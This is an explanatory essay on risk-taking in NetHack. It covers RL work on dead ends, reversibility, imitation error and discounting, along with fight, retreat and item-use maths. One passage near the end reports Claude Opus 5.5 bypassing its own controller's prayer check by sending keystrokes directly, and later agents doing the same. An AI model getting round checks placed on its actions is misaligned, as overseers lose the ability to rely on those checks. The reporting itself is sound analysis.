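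To avoid instant deaths, a player has to know the relevant rules and apply them every time. Kenny notes that a model can explain a monster's dangers well and then fail to act on that knowledge. Developers can also remove such deaths. Poison in NetHack used to have a small chance of killing outright, and NetHackWiki's *NetHack 5.0.0* lists the removal of that rule among the new version's changes. Poison can still take away many hit points at once, but a healthy character now has a chance to respond.

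### Losses that leave the game going

A player who puts a wand of cancellation into a bag of holding, a magic bag that makes its contents lighter, blows up the bag and loses what was inside. Wishes can also be wasted, since a player who wishes for something useless can't get the wish back. The player can still win after either mistake, but has less protection for the rest of the game.

Angering a god does damage that the player can't see. According to NetHackWiki, praying too soon raises a hidden measure of the god's anger by one and lowers Luck, which is also hidden, by three. While the god is angry, prayer only brings punishment. The player can usually calm the god by sacrificing fresh corpses at an altar, but until then the character has no emergency cure. The anger can also kill in unexpected ways. *Nethack*, a web page by a player who needed almost ten years to win for the first time,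 lists several "stupid deaths", including one in which the player spoke to a priest while the god was angry and the priest killed the character.

Some mistakes make the game unwinnable without hurting the character. NetHack's final ritual requires the Bell of Opening, which comes from the Quest, and the Quest's leader turns away characters who have converted to another god. Fandom's NetHack wiki therefore warns against converting at an altar before the Quest, although special items can rescue some of these games. Otherwise the character may be strong, well equipped and able to survive for thousands more turns, but the best it can do is leave the dungeon with the other ritual items.

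Other situations look hopeless but can still be won. According to NetHackWiki, a player who locks vital items in Vlad's Tower and destroys the keys can still win by luring in a monster that covets those items and letting it fetch them. Telling whether a game is still winnable can therefore take very detailed knowledge of the rules.

### A chain of small errors, turn by turn

The following game is invented, but it follows NetHack's rules for prayer. NetHack keeps a hidden prayer count, which starts at 300 and normally falls by one each turn. According to an answer on Stack Exchange, a character in major trouble can pray safely once the count is 200 or less. Major trouble includes having five hit points or fewer, according to the NetHack 3.6.6 source code hosted by DragonFly BSD. A successful prayer resets the count to a random number, often several hundred.

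This character has at most 40 hit points, moves one square per turn and carries no escape items.

| Turn | What happens | Hit points | What would still save the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Weak from hunger, it prays although it has food. The prayer works and the count becomes 650. | 40 | Avoiding serious danger until turn 3,450 |
| 3,290 | After a fight, it goes downstairs without resting. | 22 | Going back up to rest |
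| 3,300 | It kills a dwarf, but only just. | 5 | Walking ten squares to the stairs and going up to rest |
| 3,301 | It prays with the count at 349. The prayer fails and angers the god. | 5 | The same |
| 3,304 | It sets off down an unexplored corridor to find a quiet place. | 5 | Turning back |
| 3,320 | It passes the opening of a side passage. | 5 | Turning back |
| 3,324 | It keeps walking. | 5 | Turning back, for the last time |
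| 3,330 | Three elves come out of the side passage, ten squares behind it. | 5 | Nothing |
| 3,345 | It reaches the end of the corridor and searches for a hidden door. There isn't one. | 5 | Nothing |
| 3,355 | An elf kills it. | 0 | |

The last chance to save this run came 31 turns before the death and six turns before the player saw any danger. If the character had turned back on turn 3,324, it would have reached the opening on turn 3,328 and been two squares past it when the elves came out. Elves move at the same speed as the character, so they would not have caught up, and they could not have followed it upstairs because monsters can do that only from an adjacent square. If it had turned back one turn later, it would have reached the opening at the same moment as the elves.

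The player could have repaired each of the earlier errors. Eating on turn 3,000 would have kept prayer available for the emergency on turn 3,301. Resting before the descent would have given the character up to 18 more hit points for the fight with the dwarf. Nothing was attacking the character when it prayed too soon, and another 149 turns of rest would have made the prayer safe. For 20 turns after the failed prayer, walking back to the stairs would still have worked.

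### How researchers define and detect dead ends

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and penalties, would say that the character was in a dead-end state well before the corridor ended. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe states from which an agent can keep acting for some time but will fail whatever it does. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A state s is a dead end if the run is still going and, for every possible policy π,

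P(failure | s, π) = 1

Whether a character is in a dead end depends on what "failure" means. A healthy character with no way to get the Bell of Opening can't ascend, but it can still walk out of the dungeon alive. It is in a dead end if failure means not ascending, but not if it means death.

Dead ends make it hard to learn by trial and error, especially when the reward is far away. Fatemi and colleagues call this combination the bridge effect. Suppose the only route to a reward is 20 steps long and half the moves at each step lead to a dead end. An agent that moves at random will get across about once in a million attempts, and each failed attempt may continue for many more steps after the agent reaches a dead end.

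Their solution is to limit how often the agent tries a dangerous action. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, give a general form of the rule. If action a in state s leads to a dead end or to immediate failure with probability at least λ, the agent should choose it with probability

π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent should therefore choose it at most 20% of the time in that state.

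The agent doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it learns them from a separate reward, which is −1 for failure and 0 for everything else. The best total it can expect from a state, V_D*(s), is the negative of the lowest achievable probability of failure, and it equals −1 only at a dead end. Q_D*(s, a) is the corresponding value when the agent takes action a first. An agent obeys the rule if it keeps π(s, a) at or below 1 + Q_D*(s, a).

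On turn 3,324 of the invented game, walking on has a value of −1 for someone who knows where the elves are, but the player doesn't know and has to average over everything that might be in the dark. The rule is also too weak for a long game. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the rule still lets an agent choose it up to 99.9% of the time, yet about 700 such actions would kill half of all characters.

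Fatemi and colleagues first tested the 2021 method on a small grid in which an agent can wander through dead-end squares for a random time before dying. The learned values correctly identified most of these squares, even before training had finished. The team then applied the method to records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among test patients who later died, it flagged 2.7% as beyond saving up to 48 hours before their records ended, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

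Nobody can replay a patient's illness with different treatment, so the records can't prove that those patients were past saving. A red flag also required only an estimated 25% minimum chance of death. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to treat a red flag as an exact dead end.

Later researchers disagreed about whose skill to assume when judging whether a state is lost. Recovery RL, an earlier method, judges danger by how the agent currently plays. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) objects that this marks some safe states as dead ends, and judges states by the best possible play instead, which leaves the agent more room to explore. This makes sense in training, but in a NetHack run that counts, a position that only an expert could survive is still deadly for an agent that can't find the expert's moves.

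The 2023 method also gives less weight to failures further in the future. If each step multiplies the weight by γ and a dead end lasts at most H steps, the danger value of a dead end is at least γ^(H−1), while safe states have a value of 0. With γ = 0.99 and H = 31, the minimum is 0.74, which is easy to tell from 0. If a character could play on for 10,000 turns after losing access to the Bell, the minimum would be practically 0, so the method could miss the loss.

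### Which actions can an agent undo?

Another approach is to ask whether the agent can get back to where it was. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines the reversibility of an action, φ(s, a), as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to state s after taking action a there. A value of 1 means the agent can always undo the action, and 0 means it never can.

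One method uses the order of events to estimate whether an action can be undone. A network sees pairs of observations from the agent's past and learns to predict which came first. Open and closed doors appear in either order, so its predictions are no better than guesses. A full potion always comes before the empty bottle, so the network learns to predict that order with high confidence, and the method treats drinking as irreversible. The agent can then be penalized for such actions, or it can reject them and choose again. One of the test games was Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which a side branch of NetHack is based, where pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable.

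Habits can mislead the network. An agent that always visits one room before another will make the walk between them look irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's behaviour varies. If it takes every available action with probability at least ρ, and it can undo an action within K steps, they prove that the estimated reversibility is at least

ρ^K / 2

This guarantee is useful only for actions that the agent can undo quickly. If ρ is one in a thousand and K is five steps, the guaranteed minimum is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is far too small to measure.

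Strictly speaking, every action in NetHack is irreversible, because the turn counter, the character's hunger and the prayer count keep changing and the game never returns to exactly the same state. An agent has to decide which changes matter, and in the invented game the hidden prayer count did. Some irreversible actions, such as killing a dangerous monster, are usually a good idea. Reversible actions can also be unsafe. The character could have undone each step down the corridor by stepping back, so a detector of irreversible actions would have allowed the whole walk.

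*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for looking only a fixed distance ahead and for using one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps, and adds a rollback that restores an earlier state. Permadeath rules out such a rollback in a real run. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses its reversibility estimate to decide when to call for human help. This suits a robot stuck in a corner better than a character with elves ten squares behind it, because by then no advice would save the character.

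### Why copied play falls apart

An agent can also learn from recorded games through behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's next action from what is on the screen. The recordings mostly show situations that the expert gets into, so after a mistake the agent may face a situation they hardly cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further from the situations it was trained on.

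Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting damage. Suppose a game lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then the copy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

The chance that the copy departs from the expert's play at some point in the game is at most Tε. In the worst case it never recovers and loses the maximum amount on each remaining step, for up to T steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound, T²ε, so doubling the length of the game can quadruple the extra loss. If the copy recovered immediately from every error, the extra loss would grow only in proportion to T.

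Permadeath comes close to this worst case. If the expert never dies in a 1,000-step game and the copy makes a fatal error once in 10,000 steps, the copy dies in about a tenth of its games and loses 500 steps on average when it does. The expected loss is therefore about 50 steps per game, compared with the bound of 100. If each error lost only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps.

The bound gives only an upper limit, and it is informative only when ε is below 1/T, because no game can lose more than T steps. In a 37,140-turn game with one decision per turn, the copy would have to disagree with the expert less than once per game on average. The bound also treats every disagreement as a possible disaster, though two different moves in NetHack may be equally good.

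Training networks to imitate another program has worked poorly in NetHack. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus recorded over 100,000 games played by AutoAscend, which won the 2021 competition, and trained several networks to imitate it. The turn counts below come from the best training run of each type.

| Player | Mean score | Mean turns per game |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network, copying only | 658 | 5,351 |
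| Best network, copying only | 1,318 | 6,088 |
| Best network with copying and practice | 1,551 | 11,435 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 19,586 |

Training on more recorded games didn't close the gap. The mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the training set grew from 10 games to 100,000. Compounding error would explain this, because further recordings add few examples of the bad positions that only a model imitating AutoAscend reaches.

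The gap may also have other causes. Each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, and the simpler ones were too weak to fit the recordings well. AutoAscend also switches between eleven explicit strategies that a copy has to infer from the screen, and giving the basic network labels for these strategies raised its mean score by about 40%. Practice through reinforcement learning, which exposes an agent to its own mistakes, raised the basic network's score from 658 to 1,204. The best copying network barely improved, from 1,318 to 1,326, though it trained more slowly and so got less practice in the same time. Piterbarg and colleagues credit practice with better error correction, but we can't tell from their scores how much of the original gap came from compounding errors.

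### Why the last blow gets the blame

A server's log would record the invented game as a death by elf. Jym, in *[s] Not protected while praying ?*, describes a real death of this sort. Elves attacked below the town in the Gnomish Mines and left the character with two hit points. Jym prayed, and a Green-elf killed the character during the prayer. Jym asked why praying had given no protection. A reply pointed to an earlier cause, which could be a previous prayer made too recently, repeated offences against the god, or bad Luck. NetHack normally displays none of these, so the elf was the only cause Jym could see.

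Early mistakes are also easy to miss because most go unpunished. A player who prays for food while carrying some will often get through the next few hundred turns without needing another prayer, and so learns nothing from the mistake. Playing on with low hit points often goes unpunished too. The player behind *Nethack* killed a dwarf king, stepped onto its square with very little health left from earlier fighting, and died to an arrow trap.

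Learning programs can also miss early mistakes, because many give less weight to outcomes that come long after a decision. If the weight falls by 1% per turn, a penalty for dying on turn 3,355 keeps 73% of its size at turn 3,324 but less than 3% at turn 3,000. If it falls by 0.1% per turn, 70% remains at turn 3,000, but the program also applies similar penalties to hundreds of harmless moves in between.

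It is fairer to judge each decision by how much it reduced the chance of survival, given what the player could have known, than to always blame the earliest error. When a character dies because it angered its god a thousand turns earlier, that offence may deserve most of the blame. In the invented game, praying on turn 3,000 made the character only slightly less safe. It was much worse to set off into an unexplored corridor on turn 3,304 with five hit points, no prayer available and a staircase ten squares away. The elf killed the character 51 turns later.

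## When should an agent fight, wait or retreat?

The character in the invented game ruined its run by choosing an unexplored corridor over a staircase ten squares away. A player has to compare the chance of winning the whole game after each option to choose well at such a moment. Winning the next fight is useful only if it raises that chance.

Let p be the chance of surviving a fight, W_f the chance of winning the game after surviving it, and W_r the chance of winning the game after a safe retreat. Fighting is right when

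p × W_f > W_r

which is the same as

p > W_r / W_f

Suppose a character has a 50% chance of winning the game if it retreats, and a 52% chance if it wins the fight, because it gains some experience and a better helmet. The fight is worth taking only if the character survives it more than 96% of the time (0.50 / 0.52). Taking the fight at 90% survival lowers the chance of winning the game from 50% to 46.8%, even though most people would call it a good fight.

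The decision depends only on the ratio of the two chances of winning the game, so a player who overestimates both by the same factor will still decide correctly. This is also why weak characters should accept risks that strong ones should refuse. If a new character has a 2% chance of winning the game after a retreat and 3% after a won fight, the fight is worth taking if the chance of surviving it is above 67%. Late in the game there is much less to gain. About 91% of characters who pick up the Amulet go on to win, and a character with that chance should refuse any fight it has less than a 91% chance of surviving, even if surviving guaranteed winning the game.

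A player who takes fifty fights at 97% survival has only a 22% chance of being alive at the end, even though each fight passes this test's 96% standard. Fights can't keep adding to the chance of winning, because a character that starts with a 50% chance can at best double it. After 23 fights at 97%, its chance of being alive is below one half, so those fights lower its overall chance of winning, however much it gains from them. An agent that judges each fight separately, and assumes that each brings the same benefit as the last, will therefore take too many fights.

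### When retreat is dangerous too

If the character might die while retreating, W_r has to be multiplied by the chance of getting away. When that chance is 80%, the survival chance needed to justify the fight in the first example falls from 96% to 77%. NetHackWiki warns new players about ants for this reason. They are fast, attack several times a turn and arrive in groups, so a character who runs from them across open floor takes hits without dealing any. The wiki advises engraving the ward "Elbereth" as soon as they appear. *A Traveler’s Companion to the Mazes of Menace* warns that attacking while standing on the engraving ruins it, so the player has to avoid attacking from that square.

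Waiting is often better than fighting immediately or retreating. In the next table, the character has a 0.5% risk of being killed while it rests, but resting raises its chance of surviving the fight from 90% to 98%.

| Choice | Survives the danger | Wins the game if it survives | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 90% | 52% | 46.8% |
| Retreat and avoid the monster | 100% | 50% | 50.0% |
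| Rest, then fight | 97.5% | 52% | 50.7% |

Nobody playing NetHack knows these percentages, and they are hard to learn from experience. Over fifty separate fights, a character with a 97% chance of surviving each one would die 1.5 times on average, and a character with a 93% chance would die 3.5 times. That difference is easy to mistake for luck, but the chance of surviving fifty such fights in a single run is 22% for the first character and less than 3% for the second.

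### How the goal changes the right move

The calculation so far is for an agent that is trying to win. Researchers often measure something else, such as score or depth, which changes the best move. Suppose a weak character finds a pick-axe, which can dig through floors. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | Deepest level after 2,000 turns | Alive after 2,000 turns | Eventually wins |
|---|---|---|---|
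| Dig straight down | 11 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Gain strength, then descend | 6 | 80% | 5% |
| Never leave the first level | 1 | 90% | 0% |

An agent that maximises depth should dig, one that maximises survival over the next 2,000 turns should stay upstairs, and only one that is trying to win should follow the middle plan. Digging and staying upstairs are each correct for the agent's goal, even if an observer might call the first reckless and the second timid.

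BALROG bases its measure of progress on how often people won from a given depth or experience level, which gives agents some reason to dig down. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually built up a strong character, so depth is partly a sign of preparation. An agent that digs there with a beginner's hit points gets the same credit without the preparation. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language models on NetHack's own score but evaluates their progress with BALROG's measure, so the training goal differs from the test goal.

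The game's score is also a poor measure of progress towards winning. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* reports that winning games by people average 6.98 million points, but a player can win with as few as 12,200, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. In practice, the median score decided the competition's ranking. Suppose one program scores 5,000 in every game, and another scores 1,000 in 60% of games and 100,000 in the rest. The first has the higher median, although the second gets much further in 40% of its games. Ranking by median therefore favours a program that protects its weak characters over one that takes risks to build a strong one.

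Time limits also change the goal. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had six language models play 2,460 games as a Valkyrie, one of the strongest professions, with at most two hours of active play and 50,000 key-level actions per game. They recorded the highest score in each game, so an agent that died kept everything it had earned. Unlike an ordinary player, an agent under those rules has reason to avoid long rests, which use up playing time, and loses almost nothing by dying near the end of the two hours.

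Researchers can also try to state the goal in the agent's instructions. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives its NetHack agents instructions that include the line "Depth matters, but so do survival, experience, and equipment." This discourages the agent from descending too quickly, but it doesn't specify how much risk of death to accept for another level of depth.

### How discounting makes death look cheap

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning discount later rewards, which is another source of recklessness. With a discount factor of γ, a reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its full value.

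| Discount factor per step | Weight after 1,000 steps | Weight after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |

Piterbarg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for the NetHack agents they trained with reinforcement learning, in games of up to 100,000 steps. With that factor, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of its value, so winning the game has practically no influence on how the agent plays the early levels.

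Discounting also limits how much an agent can lose by dying. Suppose an agent earns one point per step for as long as it lives. With γ = 0.999, all its future points together are worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 1,000

however long the game has left to run. Now offer it a fight worth 50 extra points. Retreat is worth 1,000 and a won fight 1,050, so the agent should fight if it survives more than 95.2% of the time. If 30,000 steps remain and the agent counts every point in full, the comparison is between 30,000 and 30,050, and the fight must be 99.8% safe. The discounted agent accepts a risk of death almost thirty times as large. Over ten such fights, each at the limit of what it will accept, it survives about 61% of the time, compared with 98% for the other agent.

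A discount factor of 0.999 has the same effect as a one-in-a-thousand chance, at every step, that the game ends regardless of what the player does. A player who expected this would also take points while they could.

Rewards that come thousands of steps after a move depend mostly on other moves, so learning is slow and erratic without discounting. Piterbarg and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.9999 before settling on 0.999. That choice suited agents that trained for 48 hours and were far from winning, but a higher factor might help a stronger agent more. Points earned along the way can also stand in for the distant goal, as long as the moves that earn them also help to win. However, Piterbarg and colleagues capped the reward for a single step at 10, so a very large gain counted no more than a modest one.

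A language model that plays NetHack from general knowledge doesn't use such a formula to choose its moves, so if it plays recklessly, there must be another cause.

### Survival rules in hand-written programs

AutoAscend, the winner of the 2021 competition, relies on an order of priority and doesn't calculate its chance of winning the game. The guide to its code, *AutoAscend*, describes each strategy as a condition for starting and a way of behaving, and one strategy can interrupt another. When a monster comes into view, the program stops exploring and fights. It interrupts combat for emergency healing, which can be a potion, a simple spell or prayer.

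Within a fight, the program chooses among 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, write "Elbereth", or wait. A hand-written formula scores each action, and the program takes the one with the highest score. It calculates damage with formulas from NetHack's code and never attacks certain monsters in melee, including the floating eye. It retreats when stepping away scores highest. Because the scores concern only the current fight, the program cannot detect when it has taken too many small risks over a whole game.

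The program limits longer-term risk with a few fixed thresholds. Jeurissen and colleagues report that it keeps the character on the first dungeon level until experience level 8, then descends quickly. The team's published account does not give the hit-point threshold for emergency healing.

AutoAscend's rule of waiting at least 500 turns between prayers for hunger is risky. A hidden prayer counter has to fall to 200 before the next prayer can work, so 500 turns is enough only if the last prayer set the counter to 700 or lower. An angry god killed AutoAscend's character in 204 of up to 12,288 games, or about 1.7%, though early prayer may not have caused all of those deaths. A character about to starve is still much better off praying, because the prayer will probably work.

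Human players often decide when to retreat by how many more hits they can survive, instead of by a percentage of health. In *Tartarus Sorceror*, a forum thread about Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, one player advises learning how much damage each enemy can do. A yak can deal 18 points and a death yak 30. If the next hit could kill, the player should read a scroll of blinking, which teleports the character a short distance, even if the scroll might be useful later.

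Counting how many hits a character can survive is a better guide than a rule such as "retreat below half health". Under that rule, a character with 35 of 60 hit points would keep fighting a death yak, even though two hits could kill the character. Another with 95 of 200 would retreat, despite being able to survive three of the same hits.

The same player treats a fight as an emergency if the character, even at high health, is losing hit points faster than the enemy, and stops to reconsider whenever more enemies appear. Both rules depend on how the fight is changing, so they can trigger a retreat while the character still has enough health to escape.

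RAPH, the top-ranked program among those using neural networks, learned part of this decision. Its network took control whenever a monster came close, and ordinary code handled everything else. During training, the team joined the fights together and skipped the time between them, so the network couldn't learn when to rest between fights. It spent 66% of its steps moving or striking, 21.6% on ranged attacks and 11% waiting. It wrote "Elbereth" in 0.3% of steps and prayed in 0.1%. NetHack uses the same keys to move and to strike, so these shares don't show how often it ran away.

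### The cost of too much caution

Rest stops being useful when more of it would add more risk than it removes. Suppose every hundred turns of rest carry a 0.2% risk of death. The first hundred are worth it if they raise the chance of surviving the next fight from 90% to 95%, but the character should stop resting once another hundred would raise it only from 98.0% to 98.1%.

Of the dangers of waiting, hunger did the most damage to the 2021 programs, especially those that stayed near the surface. It limits human players less. NetHackWiki tells beginners to go slowly above all else, and adds that experienced players have enough food almost all the time. Waiting also gives NetHack time to create new monsters, which can be stronger as the character's experience level rises, so a character can't make the early levels safe forever by training there.

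An agent can also stall because it misunderstands its position. In one of Singh and colleagues' games, GPT-5.6 Sol's route-planning program treated an open door as part of the wall. The agent kicked at it, concluded that the level was sealed, climbed back up and finished on the first dungeon level with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program got stuck in the same room of the same dungeon, but the agent used NetHack's travel command to reach a square beyond the door and scored 15,718. A different kind of delay occurred in Minecraft, where GPT-6 Astra spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew up its character, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

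Guarding against one kind of failure can cause another. Singh and colleagues also had models play chess, with a limit of 64 model calls per game. GPT-5.6 Luna had lost games by running out of calls, so its notes eventually included an instruction to play the first legal move on the list without comparing any others. It did so for 65% of its moves in the final round of test games, gave away pieces, and still ran out of calls in some games.

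### Misjudging a risk and failing to act on it

An agent that enters a fatal fight may have believed the fight was safe. It may also have known the danger, or had a rule that covered it, and fought anyway. In the first case, the agent needs better knowledge or more practice. In the second, it needs something that makes it use the knowledge or rule it already has. The death looks the same in the log either way, so a researcher needs the agent's estimate from before the fight, as well as its choice, to tell the two cases apart. If an agent puts its survival at 97% and similar fights kill it 20% of the time, its estimate is wrong. If it puts survival at 60%, has a safe way out and fights anyway, the estimate may be accurate and the mistake may be in its choice.

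Early tests of language models seldom separated the two. In January 2026, Kenny built a NetHack harness and tried several models in it, but they struggled. At the time, Kenny was convinced that a model could win only with a carefully hand-made harness. By September, GPT-6 Astra had written its own harness and won, so Kenny's January results no longer show what language models can do.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested older models in a simple simulated world where completing a task meant facing a lethal threat. GPT-4o often turned back, completing the task in only 33.3% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 completed it every time. The study treats the retreats as evidence of a survival instinct. They don't show which models judged the danger better, because the right choice depends on how much the task is worth compared with staying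 alive. Adding a sentence telling the models they were players in a simulation game also changed how some of them behaved. The sentence didn't change the danger, so it more likely affected the weight the models gave to survival than their estimate of the risk.

Singh and colleagues describe a clearer case of an agent not using a rule it had. Their models' weights stayed fixed, but after every ten games each model reviewed what had happened and revised its notes and programs for the next ten. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a controller program that blocks risky prayers. In an early game, the model dug down to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1, fell to 3 of 18 hit points, and bypassed the check by sending the keystrokes for prayer straight to the game. It died with a score of 576. Three hit points is low enough for a prayer to work, so the prayer most likely failed because it came too soon.

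After that death, the model added a rule to pray only through the controller. In a later game, it waited to pray until the controller allowed it, when it had 8 of 94 hit points left. The prayer restored it to full health, and the game ended with 25,822 points. But the rule was still only a note, and later agents running on the same model sometimes bypassed the controller's check and died while praying.

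Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 5,800 in the last five, while none of the other five models showed a reliable rise. Much of its early jump came from three games in which it had no digging tool and followed its own rule to gain experience by killing monsters before going deeper. Three games are weak evidence that the rule helped, though, and the round averages later swung between about 3,500 and 16,700. Claude Opus 5 had three times as much code as Opus 5.5 by the same stage but scored about a fifth as many points, so the amount of code a model wrote doesn't explain the difference.

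Chess allowed a more systematic test, because a strong chess engine can identify bad moves. For each mistake, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether the agent had a note or program that covered it, and whether the agent had used it. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its relevant notes and programs in about 98% of decisions, and GPT-5.5 in about 28%. The models that used theirs almost every time made fewer than half as many mistakes per decision. Between 83% and 99% of the mistakes they still made happened while they were using a relevant note or program, so the advice was inadequate or they applied it badly. This suggests that a weak agent would improve a good deal if it followed its own rules, while a strong agent needs better rules. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and NetHack has no equivalent engine to grade each move.

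A rule can also fail because of where it sits in the agent's software. GPT-5.5 kept adding notes and checks against one losing pawn capture, but its table of prepared opening moves supplied a move before any of the checks ran, so GPT-5.5 was still making the capture in the last round.

A harness could prevent failures like the early prayer by refusing any prayer that hasn't passed the check, but the check has to compare praying with the alternatives, as the formula for fighting does. Otherwise it would be too strict for a character with no other way to survive. If the next blow will kill the character and it can't escape, a prayer with a 10% chance of working is its best move, even though the same prayer would be a blunder ten turns earlier with a staircase nearby. With 3 of 18 hit points on level 11, Opus 5.5 may not have had a good alternative left. If so, the decision that lost it the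 game was to dig that far down at experience level 1.

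## When does saving scarce items help, and when does it kill?

A character with 3 of 18 hit points still has a choice if it has saved a good healing potion. A saved consumable can rescue the character from a worse emergency later, but it is worth nothing if the character dies before using it.

### One item and three fights

Suppose three fights remain in a run, and the player has one item that removes all the danger from one of them. Each fight has an 80% chance of being mild, with a 5% risk of death, and a 20% chance of being severe, with a 40% risk. The player can tell which kind a fight is before deciding whether to use the item on it.

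Without the item, the average chance of surviving a fight is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

A player who never uses the item has a 0.88³, or 68%, chance of surviving all three fights. Using it in the first fight makes that fight safe, which raises the chance to 0.88², or 77%.

It is better to save the item for the first severe fight, or for the last fight if no severe one comes earlier. To find the chance of survival under this rule, work backwards from the end:

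- With one fight left, the item makes survival certain.
- With two left, a mild fight costs 5% and leaves the item for the last one. A severe fight uses up the item, and the player faces the last fight without it. The total is 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.936.
- With three left, the same reasoning gives 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.936 + 0.2 × 0.88² = 0.866, or 87%.

Before rounding, this rule beats using the item at once by about nine percentage points, entirely because the player can tell severe fights from mild ones. A player who can't tell them apart survives 77% of the time, whichever fight they use the item in. Recognising half of the severe fights raises survival to about 82%. A player who recognises all of them but saves the item for something even worse never uses it, because no worse fight comes, and survival falls back to 68%.

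Even a player who uses the item perfectly sometimes dies without using it. Under the best rule, the character dies in 13.4% of all runs, including 7% in which it dies in a mild fight with the item unused. More than half of the deaths therefore look like hoarding, although the player made no mistake.

### How stock and time left change the rule

Let V_with be the chance of surviving all the later fights with the item still in hand, and V_without the chance without it. The player should use the item now if the risk of death in the present fight, d, satisfies

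d > 1 − V_without / V_with

In the first of the three fights, the break-even risk is 1 − 0.774 / 0.936, or about 17%. The next table lists the break-even risk for other cases, assuming later fights have the same odds as before.

| Fights left, counting this one | One item | Two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 17% | 6% | any risk |
| 2 | 12% | any risk | any risk |
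| 1 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

A player with plenty of items and little of the game left should spend them on almost anything. The first item helps the most, raising survival over three fights from 68% to 87%, while a second raises it only to 95%.

Limited space is another reason to use items early. Suppose the player can carry only one item and is certain to find a replacement after the first fight. Using the item they have in that fight, even if it is mild, gives a 94% chance of survival. Saving it when the fight is mild gives 89%, because the player then has to leave the replacement behind.

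### Potions, prayers and wishes in NetHack

NetHack players don't know how many emergencies lie ahead, so they can't look up the right threshold for using an item in a table, but they know roughly how far through the game they are. A character on the Astral Plane, the final level, has almost nothing left to save items for and should drink any potion that improves its chance of reaching the altar.

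An ordinary potion of healing restores 15 hit points on average, and drinking it takes a move. If the monsters deal 20 points a turn, a character who drinks one still loses about 5 hit points that turn. The potion works best when the fight is nearly won, or when the damage is slow enough that 15 hit points last several turns. Otherwise, an escape item is usually better.

A scroll of teleportation doesn't work on levels that block teleporting, which include Medusa's island and the castle, so it doesn't help a player to save their only scroll for the castle.

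Prayer comes back, so a character should use it more readily than a one-off item. The risk of praying now is that another emergency comes before prayer is available again. If emergencies arrive at random, on average once every 5,000 turns, the chance of one within a thousand turns of a prayer is about 18%. Unused prayers also don't build up, so a character who hasn't prayed for 5,000 turns still has only one available. Even so, the character in the invented game wasted a prayer when it could have eaten instead, and AutoAscend made the opposite mistake of praying too late.

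The order in which a character eats food matters more than the amount. It makes sense to eat fresh corpses first and save food rations, because corpses soon become dangerous to eat, while a ration keeps and feeds a character for 800 turns. Eating everything early is also risky, since a character who is already full can choke.

Players usually do best to spend a wish soon, because the best things to wish for give lasting protection. If an item halved the risk in every fight from then on, a character who wore it from the first of the three fights would survive 83% of the time, compared with 73% for one who waited until the last. Waiting makes sense mainly when the player doesn't yet know which protection the character will lack.

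Saved items add weight. A potion weighs 20 units and a scroll 5, and a character who carries too much slows down, which makes it harder to run away. A large hoard can therefore help cause the emergency it was meant for. It can also shrink before the player needs it, because fire burns scrolls and boils potions, cold shatters potions, and nymphs steal items.

### Why unknown items stay in the pack

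About one in nine randomly generated potions in NetHack is some kind of healing potion. A player who drinks an unknown potion in an emergency will probably waste the turn, and may fall asleep in front of a monster. Drinking it somewhere safe is less dangerous but still uses it up, so players who have only one of an unknown potion tend to keep it unused.

Testing an unidentified potion is more worthwhile when the player has three of the same description, because drinking one in safety leaves two whose effect the player knows. It is also worth more early in a run, because the player will recognise every later potion of that kind. But early on, players have few duplicates and few hit points to spare for a bad result, so the habit of putting off the test is understandable.

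An unknown item should be easy to give up under the formula, because it adds little to the chance of surviving later fights and so V_with is barely higher than V_without. A player who imagines the best thing the item could be will value it much more highly and keep it too long.

### Do people really hoard?

Players of role-playing games often joke about finishing with a bag full of potions they were saving for a worse fight. The Crawl player who advised others to read a scroll of blinking, even if it might be useful later, was arguing against the same habit. Jokes and forum advice show that players recognise hoarding, but they are weak evidence of how common it is and don't show how many runs players lose because of it.

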